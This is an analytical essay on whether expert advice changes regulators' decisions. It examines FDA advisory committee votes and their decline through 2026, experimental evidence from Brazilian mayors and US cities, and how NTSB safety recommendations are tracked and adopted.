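| Total | 162 | 45 | 207 |

The FDA and its advisory committees agreed on 182 of 207 drugs (87.9 per cent). They both favoured 142 and both opposed 40. In total, the committees favoured 147 drugs (71.0 per cent) and the FDA approved 162 (78.3 per cent). If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, both would favour a drug in 0.710 × 0.783 = 55.6 per cent of cases and both would oppose it in 0.290 × 0.217 = 6.3 per cent, so they would agree 61.9 per cent of the time by chance.

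Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance:

(0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.68

Agreement between the FDA and its committees was thus about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect, so their decisions are clearly related. The one-year figures give almost the same result, 0.69, even though the disagreements then ran mostly in the opposite direction. This measure of agreement does not show whether the FDA or its committees were stricter.

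### Why the agreement rate does not measure influence

Two judges who never communicate can reach a kappa of this size if they look at the same evidence. Suppose the FDA and a committee each study the trial data alone, reach the right answer for 94 per cent of drugs, and make mistakes that are unrelated to the other's. They will agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89 per cent, of drugs. If three quarters of the drugs deserve approval, kappa will be 0.72. Both figures are slightly higher than the real ones, even though the committee has no influence in this example.

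The FDA can also influence its advisers, who read its briefing documents before they vote. In July 2026 the agency wrote in its documents on deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, that the treatment had missed its main goals in the trial, which the company disputed. The committee voted 9 to 3 against it, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*. If the FDA refuses a drug after such a vote, it may be agreeing with a view it gave the committee.

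The FDA also decides which drugs a committee sees and how to word the question, as it did for aducanumab. Daval and colleagues acknowledged these problems and offered three explanations for the high rate of agreement: committees may persuade the agency, they may accurately predict the decision it would have made anyway, or the agency may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants. Their counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found only one designed to estimate the influence of committee votes.

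### The decline in consultation

While the agreement rate stayed high, the FDA consulted its committees on far fewer new drugs. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 and 59 per cent in 2011 to 8 per cent in 2020 and 6 per cent in 2021, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the FDA approved 482 new drugs over the whole period and had sent 114 of them (24 per cent) to a committee. The committees had supported 104 of these and opposed 10.

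The FDA's human drug committees also met less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in both 2020 and 2021, by Daval and colleagues' count. The 2021 figure treats one meeting with six separate votes as six meetings. Counting it once would reduce the total to 13. Meetings without a regulatory vote fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, so nearly all the remaining meetings included one.

The reasons for the decline are uncertain. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the FDA may have come to rely more on its own reviewers. The pandemic disrupted its work, but the agency could hold meetings online, and the decline began years earlier. The researchers whose figures Craven reported urged the FDA to publish criteria for sending a drug to a committee, so that outsiders could check its choices against them. In 2023 Robert Califf, who then led the agency, told an industry meeting that committees did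 not exist to produce "gladiator votes", according to Public Citizen.

### Policy in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from convening panels on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he considered the meetings a lot of work, and redundant now that the FDA was publishing its letters explaining why it rejects drugs. He wanted committees to address general questions instead, such as which outcomes a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure.

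Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that committee meetings invite comment before the agency decides, while refusal letters report a decision already made. Califf, who had overruled committees, said the agency's staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide. Tidmarsh later insisted he had "never said" the FDA would abandon the panels, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. He resigned in November.

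The FDA had already become less willing or less able to hold advisory committee meetings. It held seven between January and September 2025, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had prevented the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer drug meeting in May (*FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). The agency's leaders also held panels of a different kind, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause, which critics called one-sided.

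The FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by BioSpace. It approved two drugs after negative votes and refused one after a positive vote. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven cases would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the rate may have risen, but the evidence is thin.

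No committee reviewed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when the FDA's cancer advisers met to discuss two AstraZeneca products. Consultants quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) attributed the gap partly to tighter limits on members with industry ties and to rapid turnover among the agency's leaders, and one doubted that the meetings would continue. Votes on individual products continued in July. Besides deramiocel, a committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already rejected twice, and voted 10 to 3 in favour.

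Votes like the one on RP1 can be more useful for judging advisers' influence than votes at a first review, because the agency has already stated its position. If the agency reversed itself soon after such a vote, that would be some evidence of influence, although the company might also have supplied new data in the meantime.

The FDA's choice of panel members can make its agreement with a panel less informative. In July 2026 an FDA panel considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favours. The panel included experts who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly backed broader use of four of the peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence on their benefits and safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain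 peptides*). A count of how often the FDA agrees with its panels would treat this vote the same as one by a panel with no known leaning.

The FDA's public position had changed again by September 2026, when it announced a national search for new committee members and described the committees as "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process (FDA, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who launched the search, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December. According to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026), Sara Brenner is taking over as the agency's third leader in 2026.

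### Agreement when the agency asks less often

An agreement rate describes only the cases in which a committee voted. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA approved 482 new drugs, 104 of them (22 per cent) with a committee's support and 368 (76 per cent) without asking a committee. The agreement rate barely changed over that period, but the most that committees could have decided, if every vote had settled the outcome, fell from 55 per cent of approvals in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

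Daval and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in the agreement rate as the FDA consulted committees less often. The rate should have risen if the FDA had stopped consulting committees mainly when it expected them to object, and fallen if it had dropped easy cases and kept difficult ones, because the agency departs from divided committees more often. The two kinds of selection may have cancelled each other out, or the FDA may have cut meetings without much regard to the likely vote. The small number of votes in the later years makes it hard to tell.

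Committees can also affect drugs they never review. A company that expects a public hearing may run a better trial, and FDA reviewers may look harder for weaknesses that outside experts would notice. Counts of how often the FDA agrees with its committees don't measure this effect, which probably weakens as a hearing becomes less likely.

The counts also exclude decisions on which the agency avoided a vote. In early 2022 the FDA authorised COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. Marty Makary, then a critic of the agency, called this "a slap in the face to science". Three years later Makary was the FDA commissioner, and his subordinate Tidmarsh was telling drug companies that panels on individual drugs were unnecessary.

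## Studies that test whether advice causes decisions

Researchers have used two methods to test whether advice changes officials' decisions or merely matches what they would have decided anyway. Some have used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for measured differences between cases, to compare similar cases in advisory committee records that received different advice. Others have run field experiments that gave evidence to randomly chosen officials and then tracked what those officials did. The regressions use data from real advisory committees, but the cases they compare may differ in merit as well as in advice. The experiments make fairer comparisons, but nobody has yet run one on a regulator and its advisers.

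### Regressions on committee votes

Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, studied FDA decisions on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. They measured advice by the share of committee members who voted for approval. Their other variables included whether a drug was chemically new, whether it was on a faster review track, how much attention interest groups and the media gave its disease, and who was president. The FDA was more likely to approve a product, and approved it sooner after the meeting, when a larger share of the committee had voted for it. The president's party made no difference to how the agency treated the advice.

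A regression can hold constant only what researchers have measured, and it is hard to measure how convincing a drug's trials were. Suppose 100 drugs look identical in the data, but 50 have convincing trials and 50 do not. The committee backs 40 of the convincing drugs and 10 of the others. The FDA never looks at the votes and approves 90 per cent of the convincing drugs and 10 per cent of the others. It therefore approves 37 of the 50 drugs that the committee backed and 13 of the 50 that it opposed. A regression on these data would estimate that the committee's backing raises the chance of approval by 48 percentage points, although its true effect is zero. The same problem affects the result on speed. Forrest and colleagues found that few studies of FDA approvals took the clinical evidence into account alongside the other factors they tested.

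Lavertu and Weimer also found that the FDA tended to consult a committee when a drug was new, when the political stakes were high and when its own staff were stretched. But they could analyse this choice only for products that the FDA approved, which leaves out every product it refused after a meeting, and advice may have mattered most in those cases.

Lavertu, Walters and Weimer (2012), in *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests*, studied a committee that advises the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) on the evidence for medical treatments. CMS then decides whether Medicare will pay for them. The scientific experts' votes correlated with CMS's coverage decisions. Guest experts' votes seemed to have the most influence when the committee was divided.

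The result for guest experts is slightly better evidence of influence than a simple correlation, because an agency would reasonably look to specialists when a panel splits. However, the specialists may also judge difficult evidence more accurately than the other members, in which case their votes would predict the decision even if CMS ignored them. CMS also decides which topics go to the committee. According to CMS's *Medicare Coverage Document Guidance Documents*, asking for the committee's recommendations extends the deadline for a proposed decision from six months to nine. An agency that accepts this delay probably has real doubts, so the committee may have more influence on these topics than on a typical one.

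### Close votes, new members and a change in the voting rules

No study has used close votes, changes of membership or random assignment to estimate how a committee's advice affects an agency's decision. All 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed were observational. The few that estimated causal effects used legal reforms to study the speed of the FDA's reviews. One of these, by Olson, found that introducing fees paid by drug companies cut the average review time by 34 per cent. Forrest and colleagues called for similar designs to test the effect of committee votes.

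One reform changed how FDA advisory committees vote. Members began voting simultaneously in mid-2007, a year before the agency issued formal guidance. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds that unanimous votes fell from about 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent after the change. Drugs recommended under the new system were less likely to be withdrawn later or to receive a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

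The new system changed votes for a reason unrelated to any particular drug, as a test of influence requires. The researchers used it to study the committees' discussions and the quality of their advice. They did not estimate the FDA's response, but they reported that the proportion of drugs that committees recommended and the FDA then approved rose slightly after the change. If the FDA had required unanimous support for approval, approvals should have fallen as unanimous votes became rarer. This evidence is weak, because the drugs under review and the rules on members' conflicts of interest also changed over those years. Members also raised a wider range of topics under the new system, so the FDA received different arguments as well as different vote counts.

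Another approach is to compare FDA approval rates for drugs that narrowly won a committee vote with rates for drugs that narrowly lost. A 7 to 6 vote and a 6 to 7 vote reflect almost the same expert opinion, and members who vote simultaneously cannot easily arrange which one occurs. If the FDA approved many more of the narrow winners, the majority itself would have made the difference. That would fit the reputational account, in which a favourable vote protects an agency from blame, better than the idea that agencies learn from their advisers. However, there may be too few close votes for this comparison. If one in five of the 298 votes counted by Daval and colleagues had been that close, there would be about 30 drugs on each side, and the comparison could reliably detect only a gap in approval rates of about 36 percentage points or more.

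Changes in committee membership are also hard to use as a test of whether advice causes decisions. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) argue in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* that advisory committees make agencies more responsive to electoral politics. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their work, presidents do this by creating committees of experts who share their outlook. But a new president also appoints new agency heads, so if decisions change after a panel does, either the advisers or the officials could be responsible.

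A lottery for panel seats would avoid this problem, but it might not alter the votes much. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses transcripts and voting records from 2007 to 2020 to model how FDA committees reach their recommendations. It finds only minor differences in members' preferences on any given case. It estimates how often each committee would reach the correct recommendation, meaning one that favours a product only if it is safe and effective. The figure was above 80 per cent for seven of the fifteen committees and below 50 per cent for four. These estimates measure the quality of the advice, and an agency could still ignore an accurate committee or follow a poor one. A useful test would be whether the FDA follows its more accurate committees more closely, as it should if it consults them for information.

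### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research evidence changes what elected officials do. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities at its 2016 convention for incoming mayors. Of 1,818 mayors who attended, they randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session and did not invite the other 937. At the session, a presenter described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment, with a main estimate of 12 per cent.

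About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned mayors and tax officials without knowing which group each municipality was in. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent reported using tax reminders. Attending the session raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the effect across everyone invited was only about 4 points.

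Some other results suggest that the mayors responded to the research itself. Tax officials in the attending mayors' municipalities also held more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect, though they had not been invited. The session had no effect on online procurement, which the presenter had not discussed. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that some mayors had only learned that such letters existed, or that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. In the second case, the mayors would have been trusting the organisers rather than weighing the evidence, and an adviser could change decisions through its standing alone, whether or not its advice was sound.

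### American cities and their own trials

Unlike the mayors in Brazil, who heard about trials that other governments had run, the 30 US cities in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) had tested changes to their own letters and emails. They ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019, for instance on simpler letters to people with unpaid traffic fines, with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on such trials. From March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had adopted the new version it had tested.

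| Group of trials | Share in which the city adopted the tested version |
|---|---|
| All 73 trials | 27% |
| The tested version did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| It did better, but the difference was not statistically significant | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| That employee still worked for the city | 33% |
| The city had created a new message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
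| The city had modified a message it already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities adopted versions that had done worse in a trial almost as often as versions that had clearly succeeded. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 38 per cent in the top third, but a difference that large could be due to chance. The 55-point gap in adoption between existing and new messages was too large to be due to chance. Academics and staff of similar government teams had predicted a gap of only 11 points.

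DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so adopting a better version only means changing the wording. When a city had created a message for the trial, it usually stopped sending any message afterwards. The gap was similar for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it also appeared when comparing trials within the same city. When the researchers asked city employees who had not adopted a successful change what would have helped, the employees ranked more priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

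The outcomes the cities were trying to improve rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points, but would have risen by 2.7 if the cities had adopted every effective change.

The trials randomly assigned letters to residents, but nobody randomly assigned evidence to cities, so the study cannot show how many cities would have made the same changes without a trial. Cities also did not choose at random which trials would use existing messages. Still, DellaVigna and colleagues found some support for the explanation when they reanalysed the Brazilian data. Evidence had a larger effect on municipalities that were already sending a message, though they note that another model could explain the pattern.

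### How officials weigh what they learn

Evidence can also fail to change what officials believe, before they make any decision. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials in Brazil, mostly mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Each official could then see the result of a randomly chosen study before predicting again. On average, officials moved their predictions about a third of the way to the study's result, and about a quarter did not change theirs.

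The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not as much as the statistics would justify. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, yet the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs.

Vivalt and Coville studied how 400 people at development-bank workshops and headquarters allocated funds between programmes such as cash transfers and school meals. According to Hjort and colleagues, Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals and responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. If it exists among regulators, an advisory committee would find it harder to persuade an agency that a favoured drug does not work than that it does.

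### Would a regulator respond in the same way?

Hjort and colleagues chose the reminder letter partly because it was cheap and easy to introduce. It is also politically safe and brings in more tax. They warn that evidence might have less effect on expensive or sensitive policies. An agency that refuses a drug or tightens a pollution limit can cost a company a great deal, and the company may sue or lobby Congress. Information alone would therefore probably have less than a 10-point effect on a contested rule. A regulator whose staff already know the data also has less to learn than the mayors had.

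The mayors also did not face the pressure of a public vote, and nobody was likely to criticise them for ignoring a presentation at a convention. The Brazilian experiment therefore did not test whether officials follow advice in order to protect themselves from criticism, which may be the stronger motive when an industry is fighting the outcome.

Inertia probably matters less for drug approvals than it did for the cities, because the FDA has to answer a drug application. An agency usually has to start the process itself to add a warning to a drug already on sale or to set a stricter limit on a pollutant. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA often took no action within a year of a safety vote, which fits this pattern. If inertia is the main obstacle, we would expect agencies to ignore advice more often when following it means starting something new than when they already have to make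 a decision.

Few experiments have tested people who work in national regulation. DellaVigna and colleagues list one study, by Toma and Bell, of 192 employees at 22 US federal agencies. But those employees assessed hypothetical programmes, with no organised opponent and no consequences for being wrong.

### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would randomly select which real, contested decisions receive advice. The FDA, for example, could list the applications it considers suitable for a committee and send half of them, chosen by lottery, to one. Before the lottery, the responsible officials would record the decision they expected to make, and someone outside the agency would keep those predictions sealed. Researchers would later compare the predictions with the final decisions, the conditions attached to them and the time they took.

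The sealed predictions matter because advice can change decisions in both directions. If a committee talked the FDA out of five approvals and into five others, the approval rate would stay the same even though ten decisions had changed. The predictions also make the test much smaller. The number of cases needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately

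7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the rates in the two groups.

If committees lowered the approval rate from 78 to 68 per cent, researchers who looked only at approvals would need about 305 drugs in each group, which is more than a decade's supply of new drugs. If they instead counted decisions that differed from the sealed prediction, and found 2 per cent without a committee and 12 per cent with one, they would need about 98 drugs in each group, or four or five years' supply. If officials often changed their minds for other reasons, so that the rates were 10 and 20 per cent, the researchers would need 196 drugs in each group.

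The test could also separate the effect of the committees' information from the effect of the protection they give the agency against criticism, if half of the chosen committees advised the agency privately and half voted in public. A larger effect from the public votes would suggest that the agency was responding partly to the prospect of criticism. In the United States, open-meeting rules for advisory committees would make private advice difficult to arrange.

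The FDA would have reason to refuse, since a sealed prediction that contradicted a later decision could embarrass the agency in court. Officials might therefore write vague predictions or stubbornly stick to them. The lottery would also miss any effect that the prospect of a hearing has on a company's trials. But it need not deprive drugs of committee review. The FDA consults committees on so few new drugs that sending half of even a modest list to them by lottery could increase the number of meetings.

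An adviser that serves many authorities could run an easier test. A standards institute, for example, could brief a random half of the state agencies that regulate some hazard, compare the two groups' rules two years later, and then brief the rest. The guidance itself could be public throughout, as the research on tax letters was in Brazil. To learn how well advice works against organised opposition, the institute would have to choose a hazard on which industry was lobbying the states not to act.

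## Tracked recommendations from accident investigators and auditors

Accident investigators have no such experiments, but they do record what became of their advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) numbers its recommendations, publishes the replies and grades what each recipient did. By its own count, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the recommendations it has closed. The figure is high partly because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. Regulators resisted two of the NTSB's longest-running requests, automatic train braking and cockpit traffic displays, for many years, until in each case a fatal crash led Congress to step in.

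### How the NTSB issues and closes a recommendation

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974, because the department writes and enforces rules that an investigator might need to criticise. The board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its aviation office issued 1,357 reports that year, and only six of them led to new recommendations, 39 in all.

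An NTSB recommendation can go to a regulator, a manufacturer, a union or a state government. Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent. The reply must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it. An acceptance must include a proposed timetable and a refusal must include reasons, according to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB asks other recipients to reply by the same deadlines.

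A new recommendation has the status "Open—Await Response". When the recipient replies, NTSB staff draft a classification for the board members to approve. While work continues, the recommendation stays open, and the board marks the response as acceptable or unacceptable. The board closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, did something else that the board considers good enough, or did more than the board asked. It closes one as unacceptable if the recipient did not do enough or never replied. Closure "usually takes several years", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

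That page also describes a fairly typical success. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A part that controls the aircraft's pitch had come apart, and a small lock ring was missing from it. In 2023 the NTSB recommended changes to the maintenance instructions. The manufacturer rewrote its manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they disassemble the part, and the NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026. The new instructions follow the NTSB's findings closely, and changing a manual is cheap.

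### The acceptance rate

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent. The rate was lower for the government agencies that regulate transport, and lowest for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at 60 per cent (nine acceptable and six unacceptable). Companies, states and other recipients outside the transport department and the Coast Guard had 77 acceptable closures and five unacceptable.

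| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open at the end of 2025, with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 26 |
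| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

In 2025, the highway safety agency had a 100% acceptance rate on closed recommendations, but the NTSB considered its responses to 62 open ones unacceptable. An agency can keep its acceptance rate high by never giving a final refusal, because the rate includes only recommendations the NTSB has closed.

The same problem affects the 82 per cent figure, which covers about 13,000 closed recommendations out of more than 15,700 issued. If every open recommendation counted as not yet implemented, the rate would be about 68 per cent. It could be even lower, because the NTSB's annual figures count a recommendation once when the board issues it but once per recipient when the board closes it. The 131 recommendations of 2025 would count as 302 if counted per recipient.

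The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a stricter measure than the NTSB. It reports the share of its recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have implemented. Suppose an investigator issues 100 recommendations, and four years later 41 have closed as acceptable, nine have closed as unacceptable and 50 are still open. The NTSB's method gives 82 per cent and the GAO's gives 41 per cent. The GAO's published rate was about three quarters in the early 2020s, against a target of 80 per cent. Agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about a GAO recommendation.

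*Up in the Air*, by journalists at the Arnolt Center, found that the NTSB had sent the FAA 1,396 aviation recommendations since 2000 and had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash. The FAA did not necessarily reject the ones that were replaced, so the share it refused may be smaller.

### Who does the grading

The NTSB decides whether a recipient's action was good enough, and it reports the resulting acceptance rate to Congress as a sign of its own success. Its category for acceptable alternatives gives it room to be generous. Its figures are also not always consistent. The annual report gives 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures for 2025, while the NTSB's website, updated in August 2026, gives 67 and nine. The acceptance rates are nearly the same, at 90 and 88 per cent, but the totals differ by 49 closures without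 explanation.

An investigator's acceptance rate also depends on what it asks for, because an easy request such as the lock ring counts the same as a costly national mandate. The mix of easy and difficult requests probably affects the rate more than any effort to avoid requests that recipients are likely to refuse. The NTSB does try to make its recommendations "actionable", but a board concerned mainly with its rate would not have 197 unacceptable responses outstanding from federal agencies, or repeat a request that the FAA had already refused.

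An acceptance rate also doesn't reflect delay. A remedy put in place after 30 years counts as much as one put in place after three, even if people died in the meantime in accidents it would have prevented.

The figures understate the NTSB's influence in one respect, because they leave out improvements made without a formal recommendation. The NTSB recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a streetcar derailed in the Boston area in October 2024, investigators could not tell why the operator had passed a double-red signal, because the car had no image recorder. They stressed the value of recorders to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars in April 2025. Some of the 356 actions would have happened anyway, since the NTSB's definition includes actions that began independently of an investigation.

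### Automatic train braking

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when the crew fails to, for instance before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. The NTSB began campaigning for it after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people. In 1970 the board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study requiring automatic control. It put the technology on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements in 1990.

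The railway regulator supported research on positive train control but did not require it, because it judged that the system would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent. In 2005 it issued a rule that let railways adopt the system voluntarily. The regulator already knew the NTSB's argument well and had rejected it on cost, so more information from the board would probably not have changed its mind.

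On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October and required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash, so Chatsworth probably sped up and strengthened pending legislation.

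When the regulator wrote the detailed rule, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits over 20 years. It is unlikely to have imposed the requirement by choice, so the law probably changed the outcome. It is harder to say how much the NTSB's advice contributed to the law. The board had spent almost four decades identifying crashes that the system would have prevented, so legislators had a specific remedy available when they wanted one.

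Progress was slow even after the law passed. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia on a curve where the system was not yet working, killing eight people. That October Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with a possible further extension to 2020. The regulator announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of track that required it, half a century after the NTSB's first recommendation.

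### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route that passed close to the jet's approach path.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | The FAA restricts helicopters near the airport and temporarily stops controllers there from relying on pilots to keep clear of each other by sight |
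| 11 March 2025 | The NTSB issues two urgent recommendations, and the transportation secretary accepts both the same day |
| 14 March 2025 | The FAA announces the permanent closure of the stretch of helicopter route in question |
| December 2025 | The Senate unanimously passes the ROTOR Act |
| 23 January 2026 | An FAA rule makes the helicopter restrictions permanent |
| 27 January 2026 | The NTSB concludes its investigation and adopts 50 new recommendations |
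| 18 March 2026 | The FAA suspends separation by sight between helicopters and aeroplanes around busy airports nationwide |
| April 2026 | The House passes its own bill, the ALERT Act |
| 18 May 2026 | The NTSB publishes the FAA's formal replies |
| 7 December 2026 | House and Senate negotiators announce a final text |

The NTSB's two urgent recommendations asked the FAA to ban helicopters from part of Route 4 whenever airliners were using two particular runways, and to find an alternative route. The FAA had already begun restricting helicopters in January, according to the timeline in its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & Federal Aviation Administration Announce New Measure* (2026). The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Permanent FAA Actions* (2025) described the FAA's acceptance of the recommendations as a continuation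 of steps already under way. The FAA then went further than the NTSB had asked and closed that stretch of the route. The NTSB's advice did not prompt the temporary limits, but it may have helped make them permanent.

The nationwide suspension in March 2026 is also hard to attribute. The NTSB had criticised the system's "overreliance" on separation by sight and recommended better training in the practice. The FAA stopped using separation by sight between helicopters and aeroplanes in most controlled airspace. It credited its own year-long review of traffic data and also cited two recent conflicts, in San Antonio on 27 February and in Burbank on 2 March. Regulators also learn from crashes directly, so a change that follows both a crash and a recommendation may owe more to the crash.

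Of the 50 new recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. The Air Current reported that the FAA considered seven fully addressed by May 2026 and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. In many of its replies, the FAA promised only to review or evaluate the matter. The Army agreed, at least in intent, with seven of its eight. In July, Homendy (2026), *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the most serious gaps.

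### Eighteen years of asking for traffic displays

The clearest test of the NTSB's influence after the collision is its request for a technology called ADS-B In. Aircraft near busy airports must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has argued for requiring ADS-B In since February 2008, when the FAA was writing the rule on ADS-B Out.

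In 2021, after two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska, the NTSB recommended requiring both systems for commuter and on-demand flights. The FAA preferred voluntary adoption. When the NTSB objected in 2022, the FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that it "will not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time", and it repeated this position in 2024. The Washington collision happened a few months later. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to implement the board's earlier recommendations, including ADS-B In, among the factors that contributed to the crash.

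In May 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it would begin writing a rule, but that legislation might decide the timing and approach. The FAA had earlier refused in writing, so its reversal is better evidence of a changed decision than any acceptance rate. But the NTSB's reasoning had changed little since 2021, while in the meantime 67 people had died and Congress was preparing to impose a requirement.

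Under the agreement of 7 December, aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, as Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. Larger aircraft would need systems integrated into the cockpit. The bill would also stop the military from using an exemption for sensitive missions to make routine flights without broadcasting the aircraft's position. Congressional leaders expect to include the bill in a year-end package, possibly a government funding bill. Neither chamber had voted on the final text when the leaders announced the deal.

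The Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026) reports that lawmakers based the bill on the NTSB's recommendations. The Senate passed its version a month before the board adopted its 50 new recommendations, so the request for ADS-B In must have reached senators through the board's earlier recommendations, its summer 2025 public hearing or other advocates. The victims' families lobbied hard, and the main airline pilots' union wanted the technology. The NTSB also pressed for a stronger law, objecting that the House bill fell short of its recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. The final text includes the broad requirement the board had sought.

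### Lists that wait for a disaster

Supporters of the NTSB's system can reply that a low rate of early acceptance matters less than the public record of refusals. After a crash, legislators have little time and many competing proposals. A numbered recommendation, with the regulator's refusal on record, gives them a remedy specialists have already worked out and an agency to blame for not adopting it. Train braking and ADS-B In both fit this account.

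These cases also show how much tracked recommendations depend on a disaster to have an effect. The NTSB had been asking for automatic braking for 38 years before the Chatsworth collision and for ADS-B In for almost 17 years before the Washington collision.

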